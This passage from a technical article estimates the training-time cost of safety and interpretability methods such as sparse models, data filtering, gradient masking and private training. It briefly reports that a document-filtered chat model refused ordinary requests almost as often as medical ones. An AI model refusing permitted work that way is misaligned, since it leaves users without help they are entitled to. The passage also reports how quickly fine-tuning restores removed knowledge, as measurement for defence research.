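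The true crossover for a language model is probably higher still, because each token can use only itself and earlier tokens. An efficient softmax kernel skips the excluded half of the pairs, but the reordered calculation has no pairs to skip, so the crossover doubles to about 32,768 tokens. The reordered calculation also has to update a running table of d³ numbers, about 2.1 million per head, as it moves through the text.

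Bilinear attention also becomes less expressive on long sequences. At most d² of the n rows in its table of scores can be linearly independent, whereas with softmax all n can be. This limit starts to matter at n = d², the same length at which bilinear attention starts to need less arithmetic in the simple calculation. Training time measured on short sequences would therefore reflect neither the reduction in arithmetic nor the loss of expressiveness.

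### Bilinear feed-forward layers on their own

Evidence on the feed-forward half of the design is better. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They compared the bilinear layer with SwiGLU and with ReGLU, which uses ReLU in place of swish:

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
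| Loss after the same number of passes over the text | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes, so the bilinear model needs about 6% more data (1/0.94 − 1) to reach the same loss. It needs almost no extra training time, because its steps are faster without swish.

That speed advantage may not last. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code, such as a fused kernel, could change the result. Such a kernel could apply the baseline's swish in almost no extra time, and the new design's extra training time would then rise towards 6%. In Riggs's test only the baseline had a fused kernel, whereas in this one the baseline may have been slower than it needed to be.

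Two other results are consistent with this small increase in training time. Riggs found that bilinear layers and SwiGLU learn about equally well at 500 million parameters. In a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer, which Riggs reproduces, bilinear layers did better than several alternatives and almost as well as SwiGLU. Because the three tests used different data and model sizes, the small increase for bilinear feed-forward layers is more credible than the 4% increase for bilinear attention, which comes from one study.

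Pearce and colleagues also tried converting a finished model, which avoids pretraining a new one. They took TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and had trained on 3 trillion tokens, and gradually turned swish into a linear function over 120 million tokens. They then trained it on 280 million more. The total of 400 million tokens is about 0.013% as many as the original pretraining used. The converted model's final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that had the same additional training but kept swish. The gap of 0.049 nats was still narrowing, but expressing it as extra training time would require TinyLlama's loss curve on the new data.

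### Softmax Linear Units

An older design shows how a price can fall to zero for the wrong reason. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to reduce the number of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Elhage and colleagues discouraged this with a new activation function:

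SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, so an input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that occupies a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. To match an ordinary model, a SoLU model would need 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters. Training it on the same number of tokens would then take very roughly 43–100% more FLOPs.

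Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, after the new function. This removed the penalty, leaving loss and test scores about the same as for ordinary models. In blinded experiments, a person could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

However, LayerNorm also amplifies faint signals. If SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, the rescaling can restore its strength so that later layers can still use it. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features survive this way and are even harder to interpret than before, though they still consider the design a net improvement. Part of the reason the design doesn't slow training may be that LayerNorm lets the network keep some of the superposition that SoLU was meant to remove. Anyone who adjusts an interpretable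 design until it trains as fast as the baseline should retest its interpretability afterwards.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2025 have by far the highest reported training overhead. After every training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero.

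Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow it from start to finish. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights individually, far more than in dense models.

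Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability, both in training and in use. That is an increase of 9,900% to 99,900%. At 100 times the compute, a 24-day training run like SmolLM3's would take more than six and a half years on the same hardware.

Sparse training uses GPUs inefficiently, partly because the surviving weights are scattered, so the blocks that a GPU's matrix units multiply are almost entirely zeros. Code that skips the zeros has to run on the chip's slower general-purpose circuits, and Gao and colleagues found this worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights survive. The matrix units have a special mode for sparse matrices, but it requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights and, even in theory, only doubles the speed. To decide which weights to keep during the update, the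 program also computes a proposed change for every weight, including those that are currently zero, so this work doesn't shrink as the model becomes sparser.

Some of this overhead is fixable. For example, many neurons in the current models never activate, and Gao and colleagues expect better optimization methods and faster code to help. But they also argue that sparse models of this kind can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, even on purpose-built chips, because the wiring that routes each weight separately takes up space that could hold arithmetic circuits. The overhead could therefore shrink considerably and still be very large.

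Training a sparse model to the same loss as a dense one also affects its interpretability. When Gao and colleagues trained on more tokens, the loss improved but the circuits for individual tasks generally became larger. A developer who trained a sparse model for longer to match a dense one would therefore lose some of the interpretability that justified the extra training. Any report of the extra training time should include the circuit size measured at the same point in training.

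Gao and colleagues propose these models for study, not deployment. They want to build a series of them, up to about the capability of GPT-3, and to train small sparse models alongside existing dense ones to help explain the dense ones. A price of 10,000% may be acceptable for models used only in research.

### Experts made of a single neuron

In a mixture-of-experts model, such as the Switch Transformer, a gating network selects the blocks, called experts, that process each token. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its nonlinearity. The gating network selects eight neurons from a very large pool in each of several parallel channels. Once the neurons are selected, the whole feed-forward block is linear, and researchers can compare what it does to two words by comparing which neurons it used.

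Schug trained each design in several sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, at each of four budgets from 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. At equal FLOPs, the best single-neuron models predicted text better than the best models with dense blocks. They therefore need fewer FLOPs than dense models to reach the same loss, though estimating how many fewer would require interpolating between the budgets.

Part of this advantage has nothing to do with interpretability, because ordinary mixtures of experts also beat the dense models. A fairer baseline is the same design with a nonlinearity in each neuron. Schug found that adding one raised the perplexity at the largest budget from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function, which is an increase in loss of 0.13 to 0.15 nats. This is the clearest evidence here that leaving out the nonlinearity, which makes these experts easier to analyse, also makes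 them learn better, although the nonlinear versions may have needed different settings.

FLOPs may understate the design's training time, however. Each token uses a different small set of neurons, which in the largest models accounts for less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters. Fetching these neurons from memory could take much longer than the arithmetic, so the design could still take longer to train to a given loss. Schug tested interpretability only on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, where similar words such as names and pronouns activated similar groups of neurons. The billion-parameter models used to measure efficiency might be harder to interpret.

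### Guide Labs' concept module

The largest study comes from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models and so has a commercial interest in showing that they are cheap to train. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, insert a concept module just before the model's output layer. The module rewrites the model's internal representation h as a sum:

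h ≈ k + u + ε

Here k contains human-understandable concepts from a library of more than 33,000, u contains other concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is a remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from these three parts.

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens, with and without the module. For each of four compute budgets, they estimated the lowest loss any model size could reach, then fitted a power law to how this loss falls as compute grows. They estimated the loss floor separately.

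| Model | Exponent of loss against compute | Estimated loss floor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Ordinary with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the module's effect as a small, fixed offset and "not a scaling tax". Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post on the company's website, adds that larger models trained this way separate concepts more cleanly.

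The exponents differ by 0.010, which changes the ratio of the two losses by about 7% over a thousandfold increase in compute. According to these fits, the models with concepts start with a higher loss and catch up, rather than staying a fixed distance behind. Madsen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the concept library, which has the same size in every model, so the module holds about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million but only 4% at 8 billion. The resulting disadvantage shrinks with model size. It probably also distorts the estimated floors, since there is no obvious reason why an added constraint should lower the floor by 0.66 nats. For the ordinary model with concepts, the 90% interval for the floor runs from about 0.5 to 1.6.

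The exponents also don't give the module's total compute overhead, which depends on how much compute each family needs to reach the same loss. The extra compute per token is easy to estimate, because the module's parameters require about as much arithmetic per token as the model's other parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the module adds about 4% to the FLOPs per token. Its effect on data efficiency at that size is unknown, because Guide Labs didn't train an equivalent 8-billion-parameter model without it.

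The company's main model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model with the concept module. It trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took about 21 days on 320 A100s, and then on another 150 billion. Its loss was 2.72, while the fit to small models had predicted 2.61. Madsen and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. But with the fitted exponent of −0.072, lowering the loss from 2.72 to 2.61 would take about 1.8 times as much compute, and probably more, since loss curves flatten. An error of that size could hide a 4% increase in compute due to the concept module, or even a 50% increase. Steerling-8B also comes within about 10% of the average test score of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models differ in many ways besides the concept module, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much compute the module adds either.

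The FLOP count doesn't include the work of labeling more than a trillion training tokens with concepts, which Guide Labs did with a separate model. It also doesn't include the capability lost when the remainder ε, which nobody can interpret, is removed. Guide Labs kept ε because that loss was too large. In Steerling-8B, the known and discovered concepts account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a token's score.

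The first round of training also failed to deliver one promised benefit, that developers should be able to make the model write about a concept by strengthening it inside the module. In a late checkpoint, doing so scored 1.02 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Madsen and colleagues traced the problem to the lack of such interventions during training and added a dedicated phase for them to the final 150 billion tokens. If the design needs that phase to work as intended, the measured training time should include it.

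### The prices side by side

Where the data allow, the table converts each result to the extra training needed to reach a fixed loss. It can't show which design gives the most interpretability for that extra training, because the studies use incompatible measures of interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out the same problem in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

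| Modification | Threshold or matching rule | Unit | Price | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear attention, 500 million parameters | Loss of 3.0 | Batches | About 4% | Step time, parameter count, tuning, noise |
| The same, with its additional parameters counted | Loss of 3.0 | FLOPs | About 14% | Second set of scores, tuning, noise |
| Bilinear feed-forward layers in place of SwiGLU, 500 million parameters | Loss of 3.0 | Batches | About 0% | Tuning, noise |
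| Bilinear feed-forward layers in place of SwiGLU, 30 million parameters | Bilinear model's final loss | Passes over the text | About 6% | Larger models, more varied text |
| The same | Equal training time | Time | About 0% | Fused kernel for the baseline |
| SoLU without LayerNorm | Equal performance | FLOPs, converted from model size | Roughly 43–100% | Growth of the penalty with model size, step time |
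| SoLU with LayerNorm | Similar loss and test scores | Loss at equal size | About 0% | Features hidden by the rescaling |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Comparable capability | Compute | 9,900–99,900% | Immature code and optimization, larger circuits after longer training |
| Single-neuron linear experts in place of dense blocks | Equal FLOPs | Perplexity | Negative, size not given | Time to fetch neurons, interpretability of the larger models |
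| Concept module, 8 billion parameters | None, as there is no matching baseline | FLOPs per token | About 4% for the module's arithmetic alone | Data efficiency, labelling of the training text |

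## Pricing changes to training data, gradients and post-training

The architectures in the previous section were all meant to predict text as well as ordinary ones do. A filter that keeps dangerous material out of the training text is instead meant to make the model worse at predicting that material and no worse at anything else. A single loss threshold mixes the two effects, so a filter that works perfectly can seem to slow training.

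### One measurement for each kind of text

Researchers deal with this by splitting the validation text into a retain set, which the model should still predict well, and a forget set, which it should not. The slowdown on the retain set is the filter's drawback, and the slowdown on the forget set is its benefit.

To measure both, the experimenter trains baseline models with several compute budgets and plots a separate loss curve for each set. The threshold for each set is the modified model's final loss on it. The baseline's final loss would be a poor threshold on the forget set, because a well-filtered model might never reach it.

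The choice of validation text matters a lot. In the invented example below, 92% of ordinary web text is on general subjects, 5% is on subjects close to the dangerous one, and 3% is dangerous. The baseline's loss on each kind of text follows the same curve as in earlier sections and ends at 3.28 nats.

| Validation text | Change in loss after filtering | Apparent price |
|---|---|---|
| General subjects | −0.005 | −2% |
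| General and neighbouring subjects | About 0 | About 0% |
| All web text, including the dangerous part | +0.015 | 7% |
| Neighbouring subjects | +0.10 | 49% |
| Dangerous text | +0.50 | 421% (the benefit) |

The loss on general text falls slightly because all of the filtered model's training goes to the text that remains. An experimenter who validated on ordinary web text would report a 7% increase in training time, nearly all of which comes from the filter working as intended. Running the same filter over the validation text could produce the opposite error. If the filter also removed the neighbouring subjects, training time would appear to fall by 2%, and the damage to those subjects would go unmeasured.

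### Filtering documents or single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show real dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. The forget set was medical articles from PubMed. One retain set was biology papers from bioRxiv, and the other was papers on other subjects from arXiv and PhilPapers.

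The experiments compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops every document that a classifier judges to be medical. A token filter marks individual medical tokens so that the model learns nothing from predicting them. The strongest version of the token filter, called token removal, also replaces these tokens with a placeholder so that the model doesn't see them.

For the largest models, token removal slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, and document filtering slowed it by a factor of about 30. An unfiltered model could have matched the token-filtered model's medical loss with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for minimizing loss on a given compute budget, that unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure depends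 either on a 13-million-parameter model listed in the appendix or on extrapolating the baseline's curve beyond the data.

Document filtering is less precise because medical text is scattered. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical passages.

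Rathi and Radford show loss curves for the retain sets. Token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering at any given medical loss. On multiple-choice questions, it slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects. As they raised the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%, the loss on the retain sets rose along with the medical loss.

A high loss on the forget set can overstate a model's lack of medical knowledge. A model that was never trained to produce medical words will give them a low probability, even where it could infer their meaning. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions from two medical exams, and the filtered models scored close to chance.

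### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filters depend on good labels, because the model still learns from any dangerous document they miss. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. It reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject, here one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. Text labelled dangerous changes only the reserved part. For some of the text labelled safe, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

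The method works despite missing labels because unlabelled dangerous text also tends to change mostly the reserved part of the model. One test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens.

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared masking to two filters. The weak filter dropped the biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps. They built the baseline's loss curves from four unfiltered models with 34 to 254 million parameters.

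They report a compute penalty, which is the fraction of the baseline's compute that it could have gone without and still matched the modified model's loss. A penalty of p corresponds to a slowdown factor of 1/(1 − p). The table gives the slowdown factors, with the published penalties in brackets.

| Validation articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (the benefit) | 20 (95%) | 25 (96%) | 100 (99%) |
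| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 1.08 (7%) | 3.0 (67%) | 1.6 (38%) |
| Culture, geography, history | 0.91 (−10%) | 0.87 (−15%) | 1.05 (5%) |

On general subjects (culture, geography and history), the strict filter seems to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed loss by 13%, while masking increases it by 5%. On neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry and the environment), the strict filter triples the compute needed, and masking increases it by about 60%. An experimenter who validated only on the general subjects would therefore choose the strict filter.

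Shilov and colleagues attribute the negative prices to the extra general text that the filtered models read in place of biology. This can't fully explain the weak filter's price, because dropping 3.7% of the tokens makes room for only about 4% more of everything else. The other 6 percentage points might come from noise, an imperfect curve fit or freed capacity in a small network.

The benefits are also less certain than the drawbacks. A penalty that rounds to 99% could mean a slowdown factor anywhere from 67 to 200. The largest baseline used about 56 times as much compute as the smallest, so any factor above 56 requires extrapolating the fitted curve. The calculation also counts 6ND FLOPs for every model, so it leaves out any time the masking takes.

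Masking might save compute for a developer who wants two models, a safe one for the public and a complete one for trusted users such as medical researchers. One training run can produce both, since the complete model is the network before the reserved part is set to zero. In the standard version, however, the complete model was poor at biology, with a slowdown factor of 6.7. A looser version reduced this to 1.4, but the safe model's slowdown on biology was then only about 8. Training two separate models would avoid this compromise but take roughly twice the compute.

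### Equal training without a slowdown figure

The largest of these studies, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. It compared benchmark scores after equal numbers of tokens, rather than training time to a fixed loss, and observed no decline in unrelated abilities.

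Four combinations of filters gave average scores of 55.5% to 57.9% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the baseline. These averages suggest that filtering does little harm to general performance and may improve it, though most of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The baseline scored 47.1% on LAMBADA and the best filtered model scored 54.1%. On the other three tests together, the filtered models stayed within a point of the baseline.

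Converting these scores into an equivalent amount of training time requires knowing how quickly the baseline's scores rose during training. O'Brien and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for most of their models, so other researchers could estimate how quickly they rose. The estimates would be rough, because the learning rate is still high at intermediate checkpoints.

### How much training restores the knowledge

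If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further. The benefit of filtering the training data then depends on how much training an attacker needs to restore the missing knowledge. This can also be measured as training time to a fixed loss, using the unfiltered model's loss on the forget set as the target.

Shilov and colleagues measured recovery in tokens of biology text. The models with gradient masking and with the strict filter each needed 92 million tokens, and the model with the weak filter needed 85 million. The model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject, needed only 13 million.

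Rathi and Radford found the same weakness in RMU. It raised the loss on medical text to about three times that of token removal, yet the RMU model recovered with 13 times fewer tokens. A developer worried about attackers would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order using only the slowdown on the forget set, so it makes sense to report both the slowdown and the number of tokens needed for recovery.

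O'Brien and colleagues ran a longer attack of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and their filtered models resisted it much better than models with other safeguards. Even so, the attack took only 17 hours on two GPUs and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A determined attacker could train for far longer. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

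### The cost of running the filter

The filter itself takes compute, which belongs in the price. A classifier with n parameters needs about 2n FLOPs to read a token, and a language model with N parameters needs about 6N to train on it. Running the classifier over all the training text therefore adds a fraction of about

n / (3N)

to the cost of training. The classifier's own training comes on top, but the developer can reuse the classifier for later models.

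O'Brien and colleagues limited the compute needed for filtering by first checking documents against a keyword list and sending only the 8.4% with at least two listed terms to the classifier. The whole procedure used 2.6 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 0.83% of the compute for training the language model. About half of that was used to generate synthetic data with a much larger model. Running the classifier over the training text used only 0.25% of the training compute. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s.

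The token classifier that Rathi and Radford built takes more compute relative to their models. It combines two networks of 224 million parameters each, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards. By the formula, running it over the training text of the 1.8-billion-parameter model would add at most 8% to the compute, and training it took about another 12%. For a single model of that size, the filter could add about 20%, not counting any effect on learning. For a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, the same classifier would add about 1%.

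Developers can't save much by filtering only the later part of the training text. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### Training with preferences from the start

Some methods keep the bad text and change what the model learns from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using the standard objective and five alternatives. They tried to reduce offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code.

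The best method overall was conditional training. A scoring program puts a tag before each sentence marking it as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text that follows each tag. In use, the model generates text after the good tag. Its output had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for the standard model.

Ordinary validation loss is a poor threshold for such methods. One of the alternatives penalises the model for giving bad sentences a high probability, so its loss on unfiltered web text should rise if it works. Korbak and colleagues instead measured how far each model was from GPT-3, a much more capable model. They had GPT-3 write 4,096 short texts and calculated

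distance = average of [log p(text under GPT-3) − log p(text under the model)]

The GPT-3 term is the same for every model because all of them were tested on the same texts. A difference in distance between two models is therefore a difference in their loss on text written by GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues also plotted the distance over the course of training. These curves could show when the standard model reached the conditional model's final distance, and therefore how much more training the conditional model needed to get there. The result would favour the standard model somewhat, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the standard objective.

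The tags and the scoring would add to the compute required. If sentences average 25 tokens, the tags take up about 4% of the training text. The program that scored offensive language was based on a network with 124 million parameters, the same size as the language model. By the formula for classifiers, running it increased training compute by up to a third, though the increase would be tiny for a large language model.

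Standard models that received up to 1.6 billion tokens of further training with tags remained more offensive than the model trained with tags from the start. A developer who uses tags throughout might therefore need less safety training later, and a fair estimate of the training time that tags add would subtract that saving.

Later projects also tried to instil good behaviour during pretraining. Rathi and Radford give Google's PaLM 2 and a 2025 study of safety pretraining by Maini and colleagues as examples.

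### Private training

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, including personal details. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible outcomes,

P(outcome with one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with the other) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. To achieve it, the program changes how it calculates each update. It computes a separate gradient, or proposed change to the parameters, for each of the B examples in a batch, shortens any gradient that is too long, and adds random noise to the average:

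update = (1/B) × (sum of shortened gradients) + σ × random noise

The model still learns to predict the next token, but the updates no longer follow the ordinary loss exactly. For the same level of privacy, larger batches allow a smaller σ, so private training works best with very large batches.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of private training on models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters, using 18 levels of noise. It found that beyond a certain amount of compute, more training hardly lowers the loss. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, this happens at about 10^20 FLOPs. If the loss threshold is lower than the loss at that point, no practical amount of compute will reach it, and the developer needs more data or weaker privacy. Any estimate of the extra compute needed for private training should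 therefore state ε, δ, the amount of data, and the unit that the guarantee protects, such as a person or a passage.

The private and non-private models also need very different settings. For 10^22 FLOPs, McKenna and colleagues put the best size at about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without. A private model with settings suited to ordinary training needed over 100 times as much compute as a well-configured private model to perform equally well. An experimenter who added privacy and changed nothing else would therefore greatly overstate the extra compute that privacy requires.

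Google's VaultGemma, a differentially private model with a billion parameters, shows on a larger scale how much extra training privacy can require. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. The model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 passages, a total of 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the dataset. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,600 for SmolLM3.

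Despite this, VaultGemma performs about as well as the 2019 model GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, the largest GPT-2 scored 6%, and Gemma 3, a newer non-private Google model of similar size, scored 40%. On HellaSwag, VaultGemma scored 39%, GPT-2 scored 48%, and Gemma 3 scored 61%.

*VaultGemma* describes the gap as roughly five years of progress. Karpathy's nanochat gives a crude way to convert this into compute. The 1.8-hour run that beat GPT-2's CORE score can't have used more than about 10^20 FLOPs, while VaultGemma used about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. That suggests a slowdown factor of at least 3,000, although the two models were trained on different text and evaluated on different tests.

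To plan its training run, VaultGemma predicted loss by training five models per configuration for different lengths of time and using only their final losses. This avoids the learning-rate problem with intermediate checkpoints. The prediction was within 1% of the true loss. But at a loss of about 3 nats, 1% is 0.03 nats, which on the invented curve is equivalent to about 13% more training.

Google found no memorised passages when it tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of the training text, while all its non-private Gemma models had memorised some. However, VaultGemma's formal privacy guarantee is weaker for repeated documents, some of which appear up to seven times in the training text, because it treats each copy as a separate passage.

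Private training may also make a model less truthful, which training time to a fixed loss might not reflect. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scores models by how much of what they write is factually correct. VaultGemma averaged 43% on AI topics and 40% on science, compared with 52% and 50% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma uses an older recipe. To separate truthfulness from general ability, researchers would have to compare a private and a non-private model with the same validation loss.

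### Post-training and time to a task score

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At this stage they are no longer trying to improve its predictions of web text, so a threshold based on pretraining loss has little meaning.

Leike recounts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that some scores on standard question-answering and translation benchmarks fell when OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the InstructGPT training. Processing that text takes compute, so the recovery required extra training.

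Recent studies, such as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, still mostly compare scores before and after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison for circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. General scores hardly changed, but the protection quickly disappeared when they trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models kept theirs. A developer whose customers adapt its models might have to repeat the safety training each time, and a single comparison of scores doesn't include that extra training.

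A fixed task score could replace the loss threshold. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model only to be helpful, and it reaches 60% on a programming test after 400 steps. A second copy also receives safety training, and the developer counts its steps until it has reached 60% on the same test and gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. If that takes 460 steps of equal length, the safety training increases training time by 15%. Without the limit on harmful answers, the count could stop before the model was safe.

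Wall-clock time is usually a better unit than steps here. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and learns from their scores, so safety training that makes the answers longer also makes each step slower. As with nanochat's test score, both versions need repeated runs and the same testing schedule.

The report should also state what the percentage refers to. If post-training takes 10% of the total compute, a 15% increase in post-training compute adds 1.5% to the total, which is less than a 5% increase in pretraining compute would add.

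### Costs after training

A model that trains as fast as the baseline can still take more compute to run. Producing a token takes about a third of the FLOPs needed to train on one. If a safety method increases both by the same percentage, the extra compute for running the model exceeds the extra compute for training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For SmolLM3, that would be about 33 trillion tokens. A small slowdown in running a widely used model could therefore matter more than a large slowdown in training it.

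Safeguards that need extra computation only occasionally add less to the total. Leike describes a model that, on 10% of its tasks, writes four answers and keeps the best one. He puts the tax at 40%, but the model would have written one of the four answers anyway, so the extra computation is 30%.

Wrongly refused requests are harder to convert into training time. Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, but didn't refuse notably more ordinary requests. This difference wouldn't show up in validation loss, so the experimenter has to give both finished models the same harmless requests and report how many each one refuses.

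## Estimating the price of a full-size run

Few safety researchers can afford to train a model with more than a few billion parameters, but developers have to decide whether to use safety modifications in much larger ones. The company Reflection trained its Beam model, which uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). By the 6ND rule, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, six million times as many as the October 2025 speedrun record used.

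A modification's training-time overhead might stay constant over such a range, in which case a small test is enough. It might also rise or fall steadily. The overhead rises as models improve if the modification raises the loss floor, whereas Guide Labs' concept library has the same size in every model and so takes up a shrinking share of the arithmetic as models grow. Or the result might hold at only one size. Riggs suspects this of the poor results he got for tensor transformers at the size of GPT-2 small. A test at a single size can't distinguish between these cases.

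### A new threshold for each size

Testing several sizes requires several thresholds, because a large model passes 3.28 almost at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 for the final loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

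The table applies it to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Final loss | Tokens needed to reach 3.28 | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.49 | 4.5 billion | More than the whole run |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 1.0 billion | 5% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.6 billion | 0.3% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 0.5 billion | 0.02% |

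These figures are rough, since Hoffmann and colleagues used different text from the speedrun's and the formula describes finished runs, but they show why 3.28 is a poor threshold for the largest model. With batches of 4 million tokens, that model would pass 3.28 after about 120 steps, when its learning rate would probably still be rising. A slowdown measured there would reflect little more than how fast the two models pick up common words. A lower threshold wouldn't work for every size either. Even with unlimited data, the smallest model would only approach a loss of 2.46, so it could never reach the 1.91 at which the largest one finishes.

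The speedrun's medium track already has its own, lower target loss. An experimenter can set a target for any model size by training the baseline on a fixed number of tokens per parameter and using its final loss. That ratio should stay the same across sizes, because changing it along with model size could hide the effect of either. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of optimizers like Muon over AdamW grew with the number of tokens per parameter and shrank with model size.

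### Compute multipliers and compute-equivalent gains

Because the loss threshold differs at each model size, it helps to express each result as a compute multiplier, which is the compute the baseline needs to reach the threshold divided by the compute the modified model needs. If the modified model needs 12% more FLOPs, the multiplier is 0.89.

The same ratio is also called compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare ways of improving a model after training. They take a model trained with compute C, measure its performance with the improvement, estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to perform as well, and divide C′ by C. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several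 tests although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so its gain on those tests is more than 20.

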